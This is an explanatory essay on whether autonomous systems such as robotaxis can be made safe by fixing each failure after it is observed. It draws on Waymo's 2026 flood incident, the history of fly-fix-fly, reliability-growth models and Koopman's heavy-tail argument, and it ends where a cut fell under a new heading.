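# Can autonomous systems be made safe by fixing each mistake after it is observed?

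## What the dispute is about

An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts for long stretches without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, robots, some weapons and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves). These systems sometimes fail in situations their designers did not plan for. Engineers then correct the error and return the system to use. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether this process can make them safe. Some think that enough corrections eventually produce a safe system, while others think that new situations will always cause failures that engineers have not yet corrected.

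A 2026 case illustrates most of the dispute. On 20 April, an empty robotaxi operated by the driverless-taxi company Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove on (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The flood then washed the car into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt (Texas Public Radio, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026).

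This was an unintended contingency, a situation that the designers either did not foresee or did not provide for, in which the system acts in a way they did not intend. Somebody at Waymo had evidently thought about floods, since the car could detect one, but the car had no suitable response when it detected one on a faster road.

Several other kinds of failure can look the same in a news photograph. One is a broken part, such as a dead sensor, which can be replaced, but in San Antonio the sensing worked. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, notes that serious accidents have happened while every component worked exactly as specified. In a deliberate attack, unlike in a storm, a person picks the input to cause the failure and can keep looking until one works. Misuse means using a sound system in a way its makers ruled out, such as sending a car into weather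 that its operating rules exclude.

A system can also correctly follow a wrong instruction. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes a robotaxi that cannot make out the colour of a traffic light and asks a remote assistant, a person who helps the car over a network link. If the assistant gets the colour wrong, the car may accelerate into a red light with no reasonable way to discover the mistake in time.

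Attacks and misuse are not always clearly separate from design oversights. An attacker often exploits a contingency that the designers overlooked, and makers sometimes label as "misuse" a use they should have expected. But the dispute is mainly about the failures that remain once attacks and misuse are excluded.

Even those are not all alike. In July 2026 Waymo recalled its software again because cars might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. The company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the car might fail to recognise the zone or might give too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car that fails to recognise the zone needs better recognition, but that alone would not have saved the San Antonio car, which had recognised the danger.

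### Neighbouring terms

"Unintended contingency" is a descriptive phrase, not an established technical term. The literature more often uses "edge case", "out-of-distribution input" and "unknown unknown", which overlap with it in meaning but are not exact synonyms.

Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, argues that an edge case is a situation missing from or under-represented in a system's design or training data, whether or not people find it unusual. Training data are the recorded examples from which a machine-learning system derives its behaviour. In ordinary talk, an edge case is something rare or strange. Koopman's team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones, where such clothing is common.

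An out-of-distribution input is one that differs statistically from the training data. Koopman pictures data in two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A damp road falls between the clusters, and a frozen or flooded road lies far outside both. Some edge cases don't fit this picture well. A record of a million lottery tickets will probably contain no jackpot because the sample is too small, even though jackpots are a legitimate part of the lottery. Other edge cases combine things that are each familiar. A pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign looks much like a construction worker holding a portable one. The car should wait for the pedestrian to cross and then go, but with the worker it should stay stopped until the sign flips to "slow".

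An unknown unknown is a gap that the designers do not know they have. The term describes what people know, whereas "edge case" describes the contents of a design or a data set. A robotaxi company can know that it has never operated through an earthquake, which makes earthquakes a known gap for that company. The San Antonio flood was probably not an unknown unknown either, given the flood detection, though it may well have been an edge case.

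### Patches, and how far they reach

A patch is any change that engineers make in response to an observed failure. There are four main kinds.

The most familiar fix is a code change, in which a programmer alters the instructions that produced the bad behaviour. For the flood, this could mean making the vehicle stop when it detects deep water, instead of only slowing down. If the system learned the behaviour from data, engineers collect or create more examples of the situation that went wrong, such as encounters with school buses, and retrain it. Because they do not write the new behaviour directly, they have to check afterwards whether the system learned it.

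An added rule leaves the existing behaviour in place and adds a check or a prohibition. For example, a rule can keep the car off a road under a flood alert even if the driving software has planned a route along it. The remaining kind of patch narrows the operational design domain, the stated conditions (places, speeds, weather, times) in which a system is meant to operate. Waymo did this on the day of the accident, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding. Such a restriction can take effect within hours because it reduces the car's exposure to water without having to improve how the car handles it.

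Patches of the same kind can differ in how much they repair. A point fix removes only the observed failure, while a class fix removes the group of failures that share its cause. Marking one low crossing in San Antonio as closed during rain would have been a point fix for Waymo. Changing how its cars respond to any water they may be unable to cross would be a class fix, and both could be a few lines of code.

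Class fixes are attractive because they can cover cases that nobody has listed. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026), a paper on system safety, concedes that engineers usually cannot predict every accident scenario in a complex system, but argues that thorough hazard analysis can still prevent whole classes of accident. One of its examples is pairing male and female adapters to reduce wiring errors. If two plugs cannot physically join, engineers don't need to list the situations in which a technician might connect them by mistake.

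One incident belongs to many classes of mistake. The San Antonio failure was a case of driving into floodwater on a fast road, of driving into floodwater at all, and of detecting a possible barrier and slowing when the car should have stopped. Someone has to choose a description before choosing the fix, and no one can tell from the accident alone which description is right.

### Verification and validation

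Engineers check whether a system meets its specification (verification) and whether it is fit for its real use (validation). The two are easy to confuse. Suppose Waymo's specification had required a car to slow down when it detected possible floodwater. The San Antonio car would then have passed verification but failed validation.

An older accident, described in an Air Force account that Leveson reproduces, shows the gap more starkly. It happened in a silo for the Atlas, an early US intercontinental missile. Engineers had sized the counterweights on the silo's elevator only for raising a fuelled missile to the surface for firing. They had not considered that in peacetime a crew would have to bring the fuelled missile back down. On the first attempt, the mechanism held until the last five feet. Then the missile dropped, and the 40-foot-wide silo became a hole about 100 feet wide. The counterweights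 may have met their specification exactly, but the specification did not cover lowering a fuelled missile.

Unforeseen situations trouble validation more than verification for this reason. A specification is a finite document, and a tester can in principle work through it clause by clause. A situation that never occurred to the designers is not in it, so no test that someone derives from the specification will include that situation, and verification can finish with a clean record. Validation compares the system with the world in which it will operate, and for that world nobody has a complete list. (Verification has its own difficulties with machine learning, since nobody can write down exactly what a pedestrian looks like and the training data has to do part of the specification's job.)

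### Where the practice comes from

Correcting errors as they appear is much older than software. According to O'Reilly's *The History of System Safety*, a textbook chapter, aircraft designers before the 1940s worked from the best knowledge they had, flew the aircraft until a problem appeared or it crashed, corrected the problem, and flew again. This practice, repeated until someone judges the system safe, became known as fly-fix-fly. It was more disciplined than the name suggests, since investigators reconstructed the cause of each accident, engineers acted to prevent a recurrence, and the lessons eventually went into standards and regulations.

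Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. The Department of Defense came to see fly-fix-fly, the method of fixing faults after they appear, as too costly and, for nuclear weapons, unacceptable. The discipline of system safety, which tries to find hazards during design, grew out of that experience. The Air Force Safety Agency's *Air Force System Safety Handbook* (2000) states that the motto "identify-analyze-control" has replaced fly-fix-fly.

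"Replaced" slightly overstates the change, since military aircraft still received fixes in service under the new regime. The agency conservatively estimated that 66 safety changes to the F-14 fighter between 1973 and 1982 cost at least $110 million. In 2003, Leveson still judged fly-fix-fly very effective for airliners and nuclear power plants, because their basic designs change so slowly that past accidents remain a good guide. In *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black see the same method in the road testing of driverless cars and doubt that it suits these vehicles.

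Computer security had its own version, called penetrate and patch, in which a team breaks into a system, the maker closes the holes, and the team tries again. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) recounts that a panel under the consultant James Anderson told the US Air Force in 1972 that such patching was difficult, expensive and probably futile. In *Computer Security*, Schell (1979) called it a treadmill. His team reported implementation flaws in Honeywell's Multics system, and after Honeywell had corrected all of them, the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had created. Creating a new fault while fixing an old one is called fault reinjection. Schell's evidence comes from systems under deliberate attack, so it applies only partly to floods and roadworks.

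### Three questions that people run together

Much of the disagreement about patching comes from treating three questions as one.

One question is whether engineers can fix a single, specific error. They usually can, if only because they can nearly always forbid the system to operate where the failure happened. They do have to diagnose the cause correctly, which is harder for behaviour learned in training than for a line of code.

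*Will fixing errors one after another make the system safe enough?* This question concerns the whole sequence of failures. Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as engineers find and remove faults. Residual risk is the risk that remains after they have fixed every known failure. How fast risk falls depends on how it is spread across situations. For example, two fleets, with invented numbers, both start with one failure per 10,000 miles. In the first, all failures come from ten situations, each causing one failure per 100,000 miles. In the second, they come from a million situations, each causing one failure per 10 billion miles. Fixing ten situations perfectly removes all of the first fleet's risk but only one hundred-thousandth of the second's. The second fleet's risk has a heavy tail, meaning that very many situations, each very rare, together account for a large share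 of it.

Fault reinjection can slow the fall further. So can patch resistance, in which simple fixes cause a problem to reappear in another form instead of removing it. Waymo's trouble with floods shows how hard it is to interpret a series of failures while it is still unfolding. By September the company had updated its software to detect floodwater better, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Yet in November it paused service in San Francisco after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Getting stuck is arguably a milder failure than driving into a torrent, so this could be the old problem returning or a sign of progress.

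The dispute is partly about whether anyone can know before release that a system is safe enough. Developers and regulators often present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A system might be safe enough even if no one can show it. It might also become safe only after years of operation, in which case the people around it bear the risk while its mistakes are being corrected.

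Both sides confuse whether a particular error has been fixed with whether the whole system is safe enough. A company that announces a software update after an accident has addressed that error, but it invites the public to conclude that the system is safe. Critics make the opposite mistake when they argue that the system can never be safe enough because nobody can foresee everything. Koopman, who is skeptical of the industry's optimism, rejects that inference. He argues that engineers don't need to catch every edge case, and that the question is whether they can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk.

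There are three main positions. Defenders of correction hold that every failure provides information and that common failures appear first, so steady repair reduces the risk to an acceptable level. Opponents hold that new situations will never stop arising. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) attributes them to new inventions, the diversity of places and uses, and overlooked events that occur together. A third group accepts that surprises will continue and seeks safety instead by limiting where the system operates and preparing for situations that are new to it.

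## The case for correcting errors as they appear

Defenders of correction claim that the failure rate will fall until people can accept the remaining failures. Reaching that point doesn't require engineers to list every situation a car can encounter.

Frequent failures appear first. Suppose one fault makes a fleet's cars fail once every 10,000 miles on average, and another once every 10 million miles. By the time the fleet has driven 100,000 miles, the chance that the common fault has caused a failure is above 99.99%, while the chance for the rare one is about 1%. If all failures do about the same harm, ordinary driving therefore reveals the worst faults first, and engineers don't have to guess which ones matter most.

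After observing a failure, engineers must be able to diagnose it and remove its cause. Driverless cars make this easier because they record so much data. Waymo says its own crash data come from a wide array of sensors, while public records of crashes involving human drivers contain little about how each one happened.

A fix also reaches every copy of the system, whereas a person who learns to slow down near a hidden driveway doesn't pass that lesson on to other drivers. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports that Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars at once over a software fault that made them drive past stopped school buses, though cameras in Austin recorded further violations after the update.

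If all this holds, the failure rate keeps falling until it becomes tolerable, which for cars usually means comparing it with that of human drivers. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfect technology. The study's modelling found that releasing cars that crash only slightly less often than people do would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better cars.

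### Reliability growth in numbers

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the oldest models of reliability growth in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N faults, each of which causes failures at the same rate, φ. Whenever a fault causes a failure, someone removes it perfectly. Tian (2023), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, writes the failure rate leading up to the i-th failure as

z = φ(N − (i − 1))

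so the rate is φ times the number of faults still in the program, and it drops by the same amount with each repair.

If a fleet's software has 100 faults and each causes one failure per million miles, the fleet initially fails once every 10,000 miles.

| Faults removed | Faults left | Average miles between failures | Expected miles driven by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 20,000 | 0.69 million |
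| 90 | 10 | 100,000 | 2.26 million |
| 99 | 1 | 1 million | 4.19 million |
| 100 | 0 | no more failures | 5.19 million |

Suppose the public will accept one failure per 100,000 miles. The fleet reaches that rate after about 2.26 million miles, with ten unidentified faults still in the software. Finding them all would take more than twice as long. A single car driving 100 miles a day would need about 62 years to cover 2.26 million miles, while a thousand such cars would need 23 days.

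This result depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the number of faults is fixed at the start and that each fault is equally likely to cause a failure, independently of the others. It also assumes that every repair works completely, takes no time and adds no new fault. The cars must also keep driving in the same kind of place, since a new city could trigger faults that the old one did not. *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model* describes the model as extremely simple and its conclusions as limited in applicability.

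The model is also hard to apply to real data because nobody knows N. The standard estimate of N, based on the failures so far, sometimes equals the number of faults already found, which would mean the program has no faults left when it may still have many. So the model explains how steady repair could make a system reliable, but a company can't use it to prove that its own fleet is reliable.

A more recent model, which allows for repairs that fail, comes from critics of the method. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that companies should aim to fix whole classes of errors instead of single errors. According to the paper, reactive repair assumes that errors are finite and will all eventually emerge. It also assumes that the backlog of known but unfixed errors is temporary, like the pile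 of bug reports that peaks just after a software launch and then shrinks.

In their model there are M situations that the system can't handle. At each step the system meets one situation at random, and if it fails, the developer fixes that situation with probability p. The expected number of steps needed to fix all of them is

(M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

With 10,000 situations and repairs that work half the time, correcting every error takes about 196,000 steps. Chang and colleagues consider this long wait a serious weakness, because most of it is spent finding the last few situations.

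But the corrective view doesn't require fixing every error. In the same model, the expected share of situations still unfixed after t steps is about e^(−pt/M). With the same numbers, 90% are fixed after about 46,000 steps and 99% after about 92,000. Since every situation in the model is equally likely, the failure rate falls by the same percentages. A hundredfold improvement therefore takes less than half as long as fixing everything. This doesn't help if M is enormous or keeps growing, and Chang and colleagues say they made errors finite in order to favour the reactive side.

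### How a fleet learns

Chang and colleagues describe the usual loop for software that learns from data. The developer logs a failure and classifies it, usually with some human help, then searches stored recordings for similar scenes or collects new ones. It retrains the model on these examples and tests the new version. A sensible test includes the failures of earlier versions, since retraining can bring back an old mistake. If the new version passes, the developer releases it to the fleet and repeats the process when another failure appears.

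Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, called this loop the "data engine". In his account from that year, Tesla looked for situations where its neural network did badly, gathered more examples from customers' cars, labelled them correctly, retrained the network and sent the new version to the cars. Each round was supposed to improve both the network and its training data.

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, now tries to automate the steps between observing an error and correcting it. *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a case in which a car missed objects lying in the road. The company's software generated the hypothesis that the driving model gave too little weight to small, low obstacles that blend into the road surface. It then searched millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes to check whether the weakness was real. If it was,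 those scenes became training examples, and a simulator could produce more of them in rain, snow, glare or darkness.

This is already closer to a class fix than to a point fix. Mobileye acknowledges that the method is limited to failures that recur. It leaves aside "black swan" events, combinations of rare conditions that the company says nobody can realistically train against. Mobileye also says that collecting more driving data brings diminishing returns. It gives no failure rates from before and after a repair, so its account doesn't show how well the method works.

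Waymo makes the argument from shared experience most directly. It says its driving software has hundreds of human lifetimes of experience, counting both simulation and road miles. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week regularly encounters events that any one person may rarely see, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Waymo adds that its crash rate would not be so much lower than that of human drivers if its software couldn't handle most of what they face on the road.

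### Waymo's crash record

That crash rate is the best field evidence available for the corrective view. The table shows Waymo's latest comparison beside one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In the IIHS study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted the crashes themselves.

| Analysis | Driverless miles | Outcome | Crashes per million miles, Waymo and human | Reduction (95% interval) |
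|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any reported injury | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | same | Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Waymo | same | Serious injury or death | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million, 2021–2024 | Crash that a reasonable person would report to police | 1.28 and 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
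| Teoh and colleagues | same | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 and 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

The intervals in the Waymo rows are approximate because they are calculated as if Waymo's crashes were independent random events and the human rate were known exactly. The serious-injury figure is the least certain of the three because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

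Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and compares them with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same areas. It weights the human crash rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. When comparing crashes that caused any injury, it also raises the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Waymo did the analysis itself but publishes the underlying data. An earlier peer-reviewed study by its researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash in which the cars did significantly worse than human drivers.

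Teoh and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair in a different way. Companies had to report even tiny bumps to NHTSA, while human drivers often report nothing, so the three researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes across all companies, they judged that 159 might qualify, and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage still comes from Waymo, because no other company publishes enough to calculate a rate. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% below it in San Francisco, and about the same in Austin, where there were very few crashes to count.

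Insurance claims are consistent with the general picture. Swiss Re, a reinsurance company, worked with Waymo on a comparison covering 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the result as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. Compared with people driving newer cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. This method can't give a crash rate, but the paper reports that its results point in the same direction as those based on mileage.

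Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where these studies compare them, because only a large error could account for the whole difference.

### What the record leaves open

We can't tell from a low crash rate how much of the improvement came from patching. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey points out that human drivers can be impaired, drowsy or inattentive. A driverless car has none of these weaknesses, even before anyone has corrected its mistakes. Waymo's cars are also designed to follow speed limits, have sensors that cover every direction, and can get help from a remote assistant. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted had nobody inside who could be hurt.

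To see the effect of correction, we would want to follow the same system over time. The yearly figures from Teoh and colleagues include too few crashes to show whether Waymo improved. Its rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, while the human rate barely changed. But with only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, the 2024 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.2 times the 2023 rate.

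Waymo's more recent totals also don't show whether corrections are still making its cars safer. Waymo published the same comparison for 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. Subtracting those figures from the June ones leaves about 51 million miles, with roughly 27 injury crashes compared with the 161 predicted by the human benchmark. That is an 83% reduction, compared with 82% for all the earlier miles. If Waymo didn't revise its older counts much, its advantage over human drivers stayed roughly steady in those three months. Waymo may have already made the easy corrections. Or corrections may still be improving safety while expansion makes the driving harder, in which case a steady advantage is an achievement. The published totals can't distinguish between these explanations because Waymo pools its software versions to avoid weakening the statistics.

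The effect on deaths is even harder to measure. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers in the same places would have had only about one over that distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. A large fall in minor injuries makes a fall in deaths more likely, but the rare, severe failures, which are the last to be corrected, could have other causes.

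The averages also leave out some of the most relevant failures. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five metropolitan areas, so it excludes the car that the flood washed away in San Antonio and the failures in freeway construction zones that led to the July 2026 recall. Both happened at the edges of Waymo's service, where the company has less experience to learn from. Teoh and colleagues also note that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a driverless fleet "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

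### The example of aviation

Aviation has a far longer record of learning from failure. The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner in passenger service, and two of them broke up in flight in 1954. Investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue in the pressurised cabin, and the designers of later airliners took account of it. After a sudden change of wind brought down an airliner near Dallas in 1985, US regulators made airlines fit equipment that warns pilots of such winds. Neither measure required a list of everything that can go wrong in the air. Flying became extremely safe over decades of such corrections, and defenders of this approach expect driverless cars to follow the same pattern.

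Koopman replies that aviation became safe because people acted before crashes as well as after them. Manufacturers have to show that a new airliner meets detailed safety standards before it carries passengers. Since 1976, NASA has also run a system through which pilots and controllers report mistakes and near misses, so that airlines and regulators can act on a hazard before it kills anyone.

The reply is right about the history, but a good part of the corrective view still holds. A near-miss report is still an observed failure, and whatever an airline changes because of it is still a patch, though one learned with much less harm than a crash causes. Aviation's record does show that patching alone didn't make flying safe. Crash investigators were correcting aircraft that had already passed a demanding review, and whose designs, as Leveson noted, change slowly. A robotaxi company that changes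 its software often and enters several new cities a year has less reason to expect its old lessons to keep applying.

### Where critics accept the method

Much of the criticism does not apply when a system already has few faults. In the Jelinski–Moranda example, a fleet that starts with ten faults begins at the failure rate that a fleet starting with a hundred reaches only after 2.26 million miles.

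Fixing errors as they appear also works better if the number of possible errors is finite. Chang and colleagues agree that a finite number seems a reasonable assumption for a system with a fixed, known set of tasks. They also concede that if each error has a separate cause, fixing errors one by one works nearly as well as fixing them in groups. Small fixes are safer than large ones because engineers can more easily check their side effects. Chang and colleagues warn that each full retraining could reintroduce faults.

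Low stakes matter at least as much, because the method needs failures to learn from. Releasing new AI models to a few users at a time follows the same logic, since it limits the harm from early mistakes. An easy case would be a robot that sorts parcels of a dozen known sizes behind a fence. It will drop some parcels in its first month, and engineers can adjust its grip after each drop until it drops very few. A robotaxi is a harder case because it carries passengers through open streets, where even an early failure can kill someone.

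## The case that new situations never run out

The calculations in favour of steady repair all assume a fixed number of faults or unhandled situations, such as a hundred in one example and ten thousand in another. Opponents of the corrective view object that the number is too large for any fleet to work through, or that new situations keep arriving while engineers deal with the old ones.

Marron and colleagues, from the Weizmann Institute of Science and IBM, argue that an engineer clearly cannot predict every condition that an autonomous system may meet. They give five reasons. People will invent new objects after the system enters service, and its owners may not install the updates that would prepare it for them. Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money, and count on bystanders to help. A successful product ends up in places that its developers never studied. In a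 setting with many people and machines, the possible combinations of events grow exponentially, and no testing tool can analyse them all. Finally, attackers look for whatever the developers did not prepare for.

Attacks fall outside this dispute. Developers could close the gaps they knowingly leave if they were willing to pay for it. Inventions, unfamiliar places and combinations are harder to deal with, because spending more money and care on design would reduce the problems they cause but not end them.

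The paper also defines an object or event as unexpected for a system if the system has no concept for it, or has the concept but can't match the object or event to it at the time. This definition doesn't depend on anyone feeling surprised. A tsunami is unexpected in the first sense for a car whose software has no category for a wave on a road. A stop sign is unexpected in the second sense if the car fails to recognise it because a branch hides half of it.

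Sifakis and Harel (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, reach a similar conclusion about risk analysis. Existing methods assume that engineers can work out all the causes of danger during design, and the two computer scientists don't find this realistic for a system in a complex environment. (David Harel is an author of both papers, so they don't count as independent support.)

### Ordinary things in new combinations

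A situation can be new even when everything in it is familiar. Koopman describes a pedestrian who rests a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker who holds a portable one. Any good set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but a car trained on it may still confuse the pedestrian with the worker. It may take the worker for a pedestrian, stop, see that nobody is crossing, and drive into the roadworks. Or it may take the pedestrian for a worker and wait for a "slow" sign that never appears.

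Several clues could help the car tell the two apart, but each can mislead. The worker probably wears a high-visibility jacket, though a pedestrian might too. Roadworks may be in view, or they may be around the corner. The pole of a hand-held sign may rest on the road surface instead of beside it. A detailed map could show where the permanent signs are, if the car has one and it is accurate.

Schools produce more variations. A car should stay stopped while a crossing guard holds up a stop sign but ignore the sign when the guard lets it hang at his side. It should obey the stop sign on a school bus only when the sign is extended. Koopman also asks how the car will respond to a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. Sometimes the fact the car needs isn't visible, as when students dash from their bus across a busy road because a university class starts in a few minutes.

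A small calculation shows how quickly combinations multiply. Suppose that 20 features describe every traffic scene, among them the weather, the light, the road surface and what the nearest person is doing, and that each feature can take five values. The number of possible scenes is

5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion

If a thousand cars each encountered a different scene every second, day and night, they would need about 3,000 years to encounter every scene. Adding one more feature with five possible values would increase that to 15,000 years.

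*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to the inside of the machine. If a car has 100 subsystems and any six can interact to cause a problem, the essay counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong. That figure counts each group of six once for every order in which it could be listed, and it lets a subsystem appear more than once. There are about 1.2 billion different groups of six, which is still too many to test or patch one at a time.

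### Most combinations don't matter

The number of possible scenes is much larger than the number of lessons a car has to learn, because most differences between scenes don't change what the car should do. It should stop for a child in the road whether the sky is clear or cloudy. In the example with 20 features, a single rule about one value of one feature ("if a worker is holding up a stop sign, stay stopped") applies to 5¹⁹ scenes, or about 19 trillion.

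People who collect difficult driving scenes make the same distinction. *nuReasoning* (2026), a data set of rare driving situations, counts a scene with a rare object as valuable only if the object makes the car do something that matters, such as brake.

Evidence from ordinary software also suggests that only a few conditions have to combine to cause a failure. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. One of those studies covered 109 medical device recalls that had enough detail to analyse. Testing every pair of settings would have exposed 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated failure needed four conditions at once. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed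 more than six. The US standards agency, NIST, calls this pattern the interaction rule on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*.

The rule greatly reduces the testing needed. There are about three million combinations of four values from the 20 features, but each test scene contains 4,845 of them, so in the best case 625 scenes would cover them all. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that the practical number can be two or three times the ideal, which here means fewer than 2,000 scenes. Covering every combination of six values would take perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 scenes, which a simulator can run.

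This is a good answer to the raw count of 95 trillion, but it only partly applies to driving. Kuhn and colleagues warn that their method may work less well for software that reacts in real time or depends on the order of events, and driving software does both. The studies also covered conventional programs, and a system that learned from examples may fail for reasons that can't be traced to a few named settings. The larger difficulty is that somebody has to list the features first. If nobody lists whether the pole is fixed in the ground, a test plan can cover every combination of the other features and still miss Koopman's case.

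### One surprise per million miles, twice

The unlisted cases matter most if the risk has a heavy tail. Koopman (2018) shows this with two imaginary fleets in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop. Both fleets drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average. The first faces 100 types of surprise and the second faces 100,000, with all types equally common within each fleet.

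| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Average miles between surprises of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average miles between surprises of all types, before any fix | 1 million | 1 million |
| Surprises expected in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average number of times each type appears | 10 | 0.01 |
| Types that appear at least once | almost certainly all 100 | about 995 |
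| Average miles between surprises after engineers fix every type seen | none left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The chance that a given type never appears in the first fleet is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The chance that at least one of the 100 types never appears is below half a percent, so engineers who fix every type they observe have very probably fixed all 100.

In the second fleet, the chance that a given type never appears is e^(−0.01), or about 99%. The engineers see as many surprises as their colleagues but have to fix 995 different problems instead of 100, which is about ten times the work. At the end, 99,005 types remain, each still occurring once per 100 billion miles. Dividing 100 billion by 99,005 gives 1.01 million miles between surprises, a 1% improvement after a billion miles of driving and 995 perfect repairs.

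The second fleet improves very slowly with more driving. Halving its failure rate would take about 69 billion miles, roughly 255 times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Cutting it to a tenth would take about 230 billion miles.

Testing in simulation or on closed tracks is cheaper than testing on public roads, but Koopman notes on the same slides that both test only what somebody has thought of. *Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (Harel and Marron, 2021) likewise describes simulators as more varied and realistic than before, but still constrained and synthetic. A simulator can combine known features in ways no car has encountered, so it should find some of the second fleet's problems early, but it can't test a car against an object or custom that its makers left out.

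The example depends on an assumption about repairs as well as one about roads. Every repair in it is a point fix. Suppose instead that the 100,000 types fall into 100 groups of 1,000 and that engineers can remove each group with one class fix. Each group then appears once per 100 million miles, and the second fleet is in exactly the same position as the first. So the number of types isn't simply a fact about the world. It depends partly on how far each repair reaches. (The example also leaves out fault reinjection.)

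Both fleets have the same failure rate on the first day, so a company can't tell from that rate alone which kind it has. The proportion of surprises that repeat an earlier one is a better clue.

### Infinite, too many, or always changing

People who say that new situations never run out may mean that the number of possible situations is infinite, that it is finite but too large for a fleet to encounter them all, or that the set of possible situations keeps changing.

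An infinite number of new situations does not by itself show that patching will fail. A pedestrian can stand at infinitely many distances from a car, and one braking rule covers them all. Even when there are infinitely many separate problems, patching can prevent nearly all failures if most of the problems are rare enough. Suppose the most common problem causes half of all failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Fixing the ten most common would remove 99.9% of the failures, although infinitely many problems would remain.

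A large but finite number of new situations is enough to make the case against patching. Koopman's second fleet has exactly 100,000 types of surprise, yet correcting its mistakes over a billion miles is almost useless. This is the claim Koopman needs when he writes that edge cases are infinite "for practical purposes". The combinations that Marron and colleagues describe also support it, provided that enough of them require different behaviour.

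Patching can fail in a changing environment even when few problems are unsolved at any one time. Suppose 50 new types of dangerous situation appear each year in the area where a fleet drives, and engineers fix each type perfectly after the first failure. In the long run, the fleet will still have 50 failures a year, one for each new type. If it drives 500 million miles a year, that is one failure per 10 million miles, and faster repair can't lower the rate.

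This limit may be acceptable. If the fleet doubled on the same streets, it would still have about 50 such failures a year, but over twice the distance, so the risk per mile would halve. Defenders of correction can fairly say that a large fleet is the best protection against slow changes in the world. That protection weakens if the fleet grows by entering new cities, as Marron and colleagues expect successful products to do, because each city brings its own new situations. The risk per mile then falls only if the miles driven grow faster than the number of new situations.

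### Why a rule never lists all its exceptions

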